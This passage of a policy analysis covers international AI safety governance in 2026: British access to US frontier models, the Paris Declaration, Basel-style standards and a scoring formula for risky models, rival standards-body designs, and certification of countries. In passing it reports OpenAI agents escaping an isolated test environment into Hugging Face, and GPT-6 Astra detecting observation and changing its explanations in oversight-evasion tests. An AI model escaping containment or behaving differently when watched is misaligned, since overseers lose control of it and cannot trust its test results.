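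On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in an article carried by Business Standard. The administration wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", while Bloomberg described it as a change. Both accounts could be partly right if US agencies had always tested first but had previously left the British time to test before release.

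Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is known to have missed. Anthropic withheld it more than three weeks before the White House request became public, so it is unclear whether the company was following that request or being cautious after the June export controls. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as the latest models at the time. All three launched on 22 September, before the Politico report, and neither company confirmed whether the institute had tested them. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Infosecurity Magazine's statement that Washington had blocked every tester outside the United States therefore goes beyond the other evidence for every model except Mythos 5.1.

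The administration reversed its request in October. According to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which relayed a report in The Telegraph on 11 October, American developers could again give Britain early access without conflicting with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days until access returned, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 for longer than that.

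Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Google was not one of the two companies in the White House request, so his example does not show that OpenAI or Anthropic had handed over a particular model. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

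The reversal removed an American objection, but Britain's institute still has no legal power to compel developers to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Washington could also make the same request again. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on foreign technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit, though he was confident that the institute could test the current generation of models.

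The British government also had unusual resources for winning back its access. Its efforts included talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. A country with a smaller testing body and less influence in Washington would probably have had to wait for Britain to share its results.

Giving American agencies a fixed head start could meet much of the American concern. Suppose American tests take 30 days and British tests take 20. If the British can begin only after the Americans finish, the developer must wait 50 days or release the model before the British finish. If the British begin on day 10, both finish on day 30, and American agencies have ten days alone with the model to start protecting their systems. The United States would have to accept that ten days is enough, and might refuse if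 a model revealed a serious flaw in military software.

The US government also influences which companies receive models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of partners. The White House calls the arrangement voluntary. If the report is right, the home state can decide both which foreign governments test a model and which foreign companies can use it to fix their software before attackers get similar tools.

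Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to rely less on early access. They suggest that it study ways of verifying what AI systems do and help British testing companies meet recognised standards. Other governments might then need British expertise enough to offer something in return. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since offered the institute's help to other countries. But expertise cannot fully replace access, because even excellent testers cannot warn anyone about an unreleased model they have not seen.

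### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration that covers much of what a college would do. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

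The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The published results could help countries without a testing institute, though the ones they most need, such as results on hacking, are often too sensitive to publish.

The companies promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to be able to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise could matter more to people abroad than one about products on sale, since the Medicare breach involved an internal model. The governments commit to giving whistleblowers secure channels to report systemic risks without retaliation.

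The text is weaker on outside testing, saying that companies will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If the US government again asked OpenAI to withhold a model from Britain, OpenAI could comply and argue that it had kept its promise. According to Libnanews (2026), the French announcement set no timetable or penalties, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to supervising models.

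The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing information about them promptly. They have agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help", not to set up a body for this. Any such body could draw on promises from OpenAI and Anthropic, but so far it would lack the cooperation of the government that can tell both companies what to withhold.

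## Common safety standards applied by national supervisors

Under the Paris Declaration, governments and companies would share a framework for evaluating frontier models, but each government would apply it through its own officials. Bank supervisors have worked similarly since 1988, when the Basel Committee agreed on a minimum level of capital for international banks. Countries in such an arrangement keep their legal powers and agree only on the minimum each will require.

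### How Basel standards take effect

Members of the Basel Committee negotiate a standard until all of them can accept it, publish drafts for comment and collect figures from banks to estimate the effects. Central bank governors and heads of supervision then endorse the final text. The Committee cannot pass laws, so each member undertakes to write the standard into national rules by an agreed date, but no court can enforce that commitment.

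Some of the pressure to follow the agreed text comes from other supervisors. Since 2012 the committee has published which members are late, and teams of foreign supervisors have compared each member's rules with the text and graded them from "compliant" down to "non-compliant". Investors also compare banks' capital ratios, so a bank from a country with weak rules may pay more to borrow. Many countries outside the committee have adopted its standards, partly because they want foreign supervisors to let their banks in.

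This pressure does not always lead a jurisdiction to change its rules. In December 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" overall. Of the 14 parts they assessed, eight were compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. The lowest grade was for derivatives, because EU law let banks hold no capital against one type of loss on contracts with governments, pension funds and many ordinary companies. The EU nevertheless kept a version of this exemption.

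Banks that follow the same rule can get different results. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported on a test in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same hypothetical loans. Differences in their estimates could move a capital ratio of 10% down to 8% or up to 12%, although 22 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%. A common standard therefore needs agreement on how to measure risk as well as on the minimum requirement.

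### What an AI standard could measure

The computing power used to train a model is the easiest thing to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in ability. Test results are closer to what officials want to know, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the science behind these tests is not settled. Models soon reach the top score on a test, developers often leave out the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate is weak evidence about a system that has changed since the test.

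A standard could instead require procedures, such as reporting incidents within 48 hours or maintaining a way to shut a model down. Officials can check compliance fairly easily, but a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) combines several of these measures in a system modelled on Basel III, the banking standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Macro-prudential supervisors look for dangers building up across a whole industry. For example, a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on its competitors' models before any of the companies can respond. Mehta would start with the models developers use internally, which are often their most capable and which few laws cover.

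| Basel III tool | Use in banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital | Banks hold more capital against riskier assets | Developers do more testing and accept more restrictions for riskier models |
| Extra rules for the most important banks | Banks whose failure would hurt the whole system face stricter rules | "Systemically important" developers face stricter rules |
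| Counter-cyclical buffers | Banks build up capital while lending grows quickly | Safeguards tighten while AI capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Investors can compare banks | Developers publish their computing use, test results and number of incidents |
| Living wills | Banks plan for their own failure | Developers plan how to shut down or retire a dangerous model |
| Technical capacity in central banks | Officials can check what banks tell them | A government unit employs machine-learning experts |

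Each jurisdiction would have its own coordinator, such as the EU's AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute. The coordinators would use the same reporting form and recognise each other's work. Mehta thinks agreement among just the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop developers from relocating to escape the rules.

### A worked example of Mehta's formula

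The system's main number is Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR. It estimates how widely a model could do damage if it pursued aims that its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic steps of arithmetic. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is the model's reach, also from 0 to 1. It reflects the share of users and other computer systems the model could affect, compared with the most widely deployed model.

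Mehta's example is an imaginary model that a large developer uses as an internal research assistant. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model can use many tools and work on long tasks, but it cannot deploy code by itself, so A is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds other systems, so R is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵.

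The developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator cannot be sure of these scores. Autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta would use the highest plausible values, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier in the example starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the developer's incomplete disclosure places the model in that tier.

Models in that tier need at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing. An hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access to the model.

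| Tester | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The developer is 412 weighted hours short. The national institute could make up the difference in 1,030 hours with its present access, or in 412 hours with full access to the model's internals. A developer in a hurry would therefore have a reason to give outside testers better access. Host states could gain from this if the home state counted their institutes' hours.

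The last measure is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. The model refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks, so it scores 0.62, below the required 0.75.

As a result, the developer would have to limit the model's outgoing connections to an approved list and stop it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit. The developer could not add users or tools, and outsiders would have to evaluate the model before the coordinator reconsidered its tier. Mehta stresses that all the thresholds are illustrative and that the real ones would have to come from a pilot.

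National supervisors could easily disagree about such a model. If another country's officials put the highest plausible autonomy at 0.75 and reach at 0.20, they would get 4.5 × 10²⁵, and the same model would fall below the strictest tier there. A developer would prefer the lower score. Mehta proposes a standard table for scoring autonomy and reach, and would have developers publish the official result beside their own. Basel III has a similar safeguard, under which a bank that uses its own risk model cannot report risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.

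Scoring models relative to the industry causes another difficulty. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, this model's autonomy score (A) would fall from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve, even though it would be no safer. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, and would tighten requirements when capabilities rise sharply. But officials would have to revise their thresholds often to keep old models from dropping into a lower tier.

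Multiplication also makes a very capable model look almost harmless if its reach is close to zero. Mehta would therefore set a minimum value of R for capable models and recalculate whenever their reach changes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face show why that minimum matters. They were supposed to be in an isolated test environment, so officials would probably have given them a very low score for reach until they escaped.

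### Whether the numbers could give false assurance

Mehta acknowledges that AI has no accounting identity to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus shareholders' capital, so a bank that invents a loan must also invent a matching entry on the other side of its books, and an auditor can ask the supposed borrower. Nothing comparable exists for a model's autonomy. Outsiders might check the computing power against electricity bills and chip records, but A and R would still depend heavily on judgment.

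AI developers also lack much of the market pressure that supports Basel standards. A bank's lenders can demand higher interest as soon as they think it has become riskier. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, but their price mainly reflects expected profits, and an escaped agent could do most of its damage to people who own no shares.

Mehta considers the objection that the ratios would only look rigorous. They would be estimates built on other estimates, in an industry that may move too quickly for careful supervision. Officials and the public might trust a model because it had passed a test that meant very little. In the United States, Mehta would give the work to the Commerce Department's export bureau and CAISI, although neither can require incident reports and current policy favours innovation over enforcement.

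OpenAI's own results give some support to this worry. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases in one internal safety test, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and in tests of its ability to evade oversight, it began to detect when it was being observed and changed its explanations. Astra may be safer than Sol, but a lower misbehaviour rate cannot establish that if Astra can detect when it is being tested.

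Mehta replies that the system would share the purpose of Basel's tools but not their exact form, and that pilots would test the measures before anyone relied on them. In each pilot, one team would use the system to respond to a simulated incident while another used existing methods. This is a good answer for a pilot, but a weaker one once a law refers to the numbers, because officials who must decide on a release next week will use whatever threshold is in the law.

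But officials already make such decisions without agreed numbers. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, a published estimate of the risk would at least have given Anthropic and foreign governments something specific to dispute. The numbers would be most useful as a reason to examine a model more closely and least useful as proof that it is safe.

### Who would write the standard

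By December 2026, five designs had prominent backers. Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning a body of their own, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency, and the South African news site TechCentral reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a US-led international forum. Britain wants governments to agree on standards through the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

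| Design | Funding | Leadership | Power to block a release | Foreign participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly from industry | A board with a majority of independent members, plus industry, US government and open-source representatives | None at first, but later a model would have to pass its tests before deployment in the US | Covers foreign models but gives foreign governments no seats |
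| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Candidates for chief executive and chair under discussion | Not announced | Not announced |
| Amodei's federal agency | Presumably public money | Presumably government appointees | Yes, from the first day | No foreign seats described |
| Altman's forum | Not reported | The United States would lead | Not reported | Yes, but membership not reported |
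| British G20 plan | Not announced | G20 governments would negotiate, with Britain in the chair | Each country would presumably use its own powers | All G20 members, including the US and China |

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which every American brokerage firm must join. Thomas (2026) explains how it works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, inspects the firms and can fine or permanently ban them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA's rules and requires most FINRA directors to be independent of the industry. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

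Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once its methods had proved reliable, models could be required to pass the tests before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers. Companies and universities whose models fell below the frontier would be exempt.

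The White House seemed interested for a while. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported on 17 July that it was reviewing a similar plan and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved. The SEC would have overseen the body. Only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, but a draft presidential order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

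OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December.

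Their Standards Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors, according to Wallstreetcn. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, as CAISI already does. Its members had considered candidates for a leading role, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not contacted some of them. The first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta and many open-weight developers. According to Stan, the reports did not cover what enforcement powers the authority would have.

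The signatories of the September White House Accord set firmer dates at a meeting on 3 December. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. It is unclear whether all six companies will use the same standards, and the accord is still voluntary.

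Amodei compares his proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt a dangerous model's development, not just its release. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Unlike a pre-release test, these rules would cover internal models such as the one in the Medicare breach.

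Congress has not created such an agency. Tam writes in *United States* that several proposals from members of both parties would require audits, tests before release or ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. According to The Business Times, the Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely.

Altman's forum is the least developed of the designs. He proposed it in the Financial Times in July, and OpenAI has since asked the US government to lead work on global standards for AI systems that improve themselves, according to Stan. There were no reports by early December that the government had set up the forum. It would give other countries a place to discuss standards, but their influence would depend on rules that nobody has yet described.

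### Britain's plan for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. Under its proposed safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, people would stay in control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and AI would have to benefit the public.

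These principles are too broad for a supervisor to apply. Britain's AI Security Institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards, which could be more precise, before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to a Politico analysis relayed by the Greek news site enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Burnham will need both the United States and China to agree, and one senior figure close to the discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing".

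Britain intends to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids national rules that soon conflict with the common ones, but it will leave Britain with neither an agreement nor a law if the talks fail.

On 10 November the Australian government announced that it would require frontier developers to control security risks, accept independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator to enforce these duties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet said when the law would begin or which models it would cover. The plan allows for updated standards, so Australia could later adopt an international text, as countries do with Basel rules.

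### Influence over the rules

Developers have the expertise to write good tests, but they also have an interest in passing them. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. They would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested" only from neutral sources. An independent majority on the board also helps, though they warn that its members can develop conflicts of interest over time.

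An AI version of FINRA would have perhaps a dozen members, so each would have far more influence over it than a typical brokerage firm has over FINRA. Thomas argues that so few companies would also be easier to watch. He doubts they could use the rules to keep out competitors, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance adds little to that.

That argument is less convincing for open-weight developers. OpenAI could easily comply with a rule requiring every developer to be able to shut down its released models, but an open-weight developer could not comply at all. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, but it would also remove cheaper competitors. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told the outlet that many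 safety concerns are genuine, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable.

Competition law could also limit what a private authority does. Rival companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking it, whereas FINRA's members can coordinate because Congress created their system by statute. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging".

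A federal agency would not depend on the companies for money, but a president could use the agency for purposes unrelated to safety. Mehta warns that officials could pressure developers to help intelligence services or punish companies that had fallen out of favour. Possible protections include limits on how officials use the reports, appeals to a court and laws that expire unless Congress renews them. These protections would not give foreign governments a vote. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

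### How quickly the rules could change

The process for agreeing and adopting the Basel banking standards would be far too slow for AI tests. The Basel Committee completed the last part of Basel III in December 2017 and wanted it in force by 2022. EU banks began applying most of it in January 2025, and Britain delayed its own start until January 2027.

FINRA can move much faster. Minor changes to its rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A full revision often takes a few months, according to Thomas. Hassabis suggests that the body he proposes update its tests every quarter at first. The federal agency could also act quickly, but Congress would have to create it first.

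The G20 summit is almost a year away, and Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait for it, according to The Straits Times. If the Mozilla estimate is right, anyone with the hardware will be able to run models as capable as today's best long before the leaders meet.

Governments could reduce this problem by negotiating only the duties that change slowly, such as reporting incidents and allowing outside tests, and leaving the tests themselves to a technical body that updates them every few months. That would be quicker, but the body would then decide much of what the duties meant in practice, so who funds it and who sits on its board would matter even more.

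### Whether the standard could bind Chinese developers

Hassabis would apply his tests to frontier models from every country. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek or Zhipu AI submit their models. If passing became a condition of deployment in the United States, a Chinese developer with many American customers would have a reason to comply, but one that earned little there could ignore the tests.

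An American body could test a published Chinese model without permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. US law could then forbid American cloud companies from running a model that failed. But this ban would not make the developer fix the model or delay its next one, and people outside the United States could still use it.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, said in TechCentral that with voluntary standards "the outcome is only a suggestion". He argues that the Basel Committee succeeded because countries faced real consequences for non-compliance. But the committee did not fine the EU for its poor compliance grade in 2014. Any consequences came from investors and other supervisors, and Chinese AI developers would feel much less pressure from either.

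China's record in banking is more encouraging. The country joined the Basel Committee in 2009 and applies its standards through Chinese regulators. In 2013 the Committee's reviewers graded China's capital rules "compliant", a better result than the EU received the following year. They mainly assessed the written rules, not how strictly officials enforced them. Still, China was willing to adopt a foreign-looking standard when it had a say in setting it and its banks wanted to expand abroad.

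An AI standard would offer Beijing less than a banking standard does. A Chinese bank needs a foreign supervisor's permission to open a branch abroad, but a Chinese developer can reach foreign users without permission by publishing its model. China would also have reason to distrust rules written by the American companies that its developers are catching up with. Of the five plans, only the British one clearly gives China a seat, and a coalition of the willing might not include it.

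If China adopted a common standard, foreign reviewers could check some of the results by repeating the tests on published Chinese models, whereas testing a closed American model would require the developer's cooperation. But they could repeat the tests only after publication, when it would be too late to recall copies of a model that failed.

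## Certifying countries and restricting trade with those that fail

A country loses little by ignoring a voluntary standard. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set AI safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, but it leaves open how to persuade countries to take part. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies countries' regulation of AI and the certified countries restrict AI trade with the rest.

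### How certification would work

Under a proposal by Trager and colleagues, governments would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would write minimum standards together with national regulators. Its auditors would check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies, so American officials would supervise OpenAI, for example, and the IAIO would judge how well they did it. Trager and colleagues prefer this division partly because foreign inspectors inside a leading developer could learn how it trains its models and pass that knowledge on.

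In one proposed version, each country would license large data centres, the companies that train large models, and the training and release of the models themselves. Data centre operators could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The example threshold for a model is 10²⁴ FLOP. Mehta's imaginary research assistant used 300 times as much, so the IAIO would have to revise such numbers often.

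Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell that country chips and models. Governments that jointly control exports of missile or chemical weapons technology already have a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer refused by one member from going to another.

Trade penalties are usually hard to sustain because each country would rather keep trading and let others bear the loss. The IAIO could therefore make enforcing the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that governments would find this stricter version harder to agree on.

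Certification appeals to host states mainly because it covers what developers do before release. A certified home state would have to supervise internal models, such as the one in the Medicare breach. But none of the main home states would clearly pass today. The American order of June 2026 authorises no mandatory licensing, and China's 2023 Measures exclude services that developers offer only to foreigners.

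### Evidence from aviation and money laundering

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee aviation safety. It cannot ban an airline, but national authorities can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment against ICAO standards and can restrict all the airlines of a country that falls short. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican partners' flights under their own flight codes. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

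The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, does similar work on money laundering. It evaluates countries' laws and how well those laws work in practice, then publishes a "grey list" of countries with weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst. Foreign banks check business with listed countries more closely or avoid it. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

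Trager and colleagues cite results from civil aviation and anti-money-laundering regulation. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

The fall in accidents is hard to credit to the audits, because the ICAO began auditing all its members only in 1999, after aircraft, radar and pilot training had improved enormously. The FATF figures are better evidence that listing gets governments to pass laws, but they don't show whether those laws reduce money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

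They also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, with trade and finance treaties the main exception. This is only indirect support, because an AI safety agreement that used trade as a penalty would be a different kind of treaty. But the review did find signs that enforcement provisions help in other fields too.

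Both systems put the most pressure on countries that badly need foreign markets or banks. Large powers are harder to exclude. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list.

Excluding AI is also harder than excluding an aircraft, which a country can refuse to let land. A medicine designed with an uncertified model looks the same as any other medicine. Timber certifiers handle a similar problem by tracing wood through every company that buys and sells it, but tracing AI would be harder because a manufacturer may use dozens of AI tools and change them every month. If the United States were uncertified, members would in theory have to refuse any foreign product designed with American AI. They would more likely bar only AI services, which is easier to enforce but gives an uncertified country less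 to lose.

### A country's decision to join

Suppose a country earns M a year from selling AI products abroad, and a share s of that comes from certified countries. If it stays out and cannot find other buyers, it loses sM. It also loses N if certified countries stop selling it chips and other inputs. Let K be the yearly cost of joining, after subtracting any benefit from safer AI at home. The country gains by joining when sM + N > K.

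The numbers below are illustrative, with s at 0.6 for all three countries.

| | Mid-sized AI exporter | Poorer AI importer | Large country with its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI profit, M | 50 | 2 | 40 |
| Lost sales to members, sM | 30 | 1.2 | 24 |
| Loss from withheld inputs, N | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total loss from staying out | 50 | 11.2 | 29 |
| Cost of joining, K | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Does it join? | Yes | No | No |

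The poorer country stays out because a competent regulator costs a lot even when the AI industry is small. The large country has its own chips, so it loses little when members withhold theirs, and its developers can earn most of their money at home. It also expects to lose a lot by joining, because it fears that safety rules will let a rival catch up. Even if every other country joined and s rose to 1, it would lose only 45 by staying out, compared with 60 by joining.

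China resembles the large country in some ways. It has a huge home market and makes its own AI chips, though they are less advanced than the best American designs. More importantly, N includes only what a country would lose *because* it is uncertified, and the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for receiving such exports but probably not sufficient. China could therefore accept foreign audits and still not get the chips, unless the United States promised to relax its controls in return.

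The United States designs the leading AI chips but relies on Taiwan to manufacture most of them, and on the Netherlands for the most advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle greatly raise N for the United States, but they are unlikely to try because they depend on American technology and, in Taiwan's case, on American military support.

Withholding inputs also costs the countries that sell them. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales to China by ASML, the Dutch company that makes those machines. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Under a certification scheme, supplier countries would be expected to accept similar losses whenever a large customer failed its audit.

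### Why the size of the club matters

Each country that joins the club makes staying out more costly for the rest. Suppose the founders account for 25% of the world market for AI products, and countries P, Q and R for 15% each. P will join once existing members make up 20% of the market, Q at 35% and R at 50%. P joins immediately, which raises the club's share to 40%. Q then joins, raising it to 55%, followed by R, raising it to 70%. If the founders had accounted for only 15%, none of the three would have joined.

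Countries can also leave the club one after another. If a founder with 20% of the market leaves, R's remaining partners account for only 35%, so R leaves as well. That reduces the share held by Q's partners to 20%, so Q leaves, which reduces the share held by P's partners to 5%, so P leaves too. Trager and colleagues warn that losing a key market could set off such a cascade and leave a weaker agreement or none.

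Members that make chips are worth more to the club than the value of what they sell. The mid-sized exporter in the table joins once members buy more than 20% of its AI exports, because it also risks losing inputs worth 20. If the club had no important suppliers, N would be zero and the threshold would rise to 60%.

### Coalitions as a second-best solution

Snower and Twomey (2026), in *Coalition-Based Digital Governance in the Era of AI*, consider global coordination infeasible and national regulation insufficient. They recommend coalitions of countries as a second-best solution, the economic term for the best option available when the ideal is out of reach. Members would adopt compatible standards, build shared means of controlling data and coordinate enforcement. Rule-breakers would face layers of pressure, from trade conditions and soft-power monitoring to hard-power sanctions.

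Even a coalition with no frontier developer can gain leverage by pooling its markets. In the earlier example, a developer would rather leave a country worth €20 million a year to it than meet a €400 million safety demand. If 30 such countries made the demand together, leaving them all would cost the developer €600 million a year, and it would probably comply. The nine governments that signed the Paris Declaration could try this, but so far they haven't agreed on any penalties.

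Trager and colleagues see other advantages in what they call a club. Aligned countries share sensitive information more readily, and a small group can start sooner. But countries outside the club may see its rules as illegitimate and feel less obliged to follow them. Like a single host state, a coalition without the United States also could not make American officials supervise a training run.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

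The United States already leads a large coalition on AI trade, Pax Silica, but launched it in December 2025 for a different purpose, to secure the supplies that AI depends on, including minerals, energy and chips. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who created the initiative, described it as a way to help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*.

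On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls for protecting both sensitive technologies that hostile actors might steal or acquire and infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks.

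The declaration protects supply chains. It does not certify countries' safety regulation, set safety standards for AI developers, or ask members to restrict trade with countries whose oversight is weak. A country with no AI safety law could sign it. One of the five proposed working groups would cover the security and resilience of AI and might discuss testing, but another would cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks". In June, 35 signatories of a separate Pax Silica statement had promised to promote regulation favourable to innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026).

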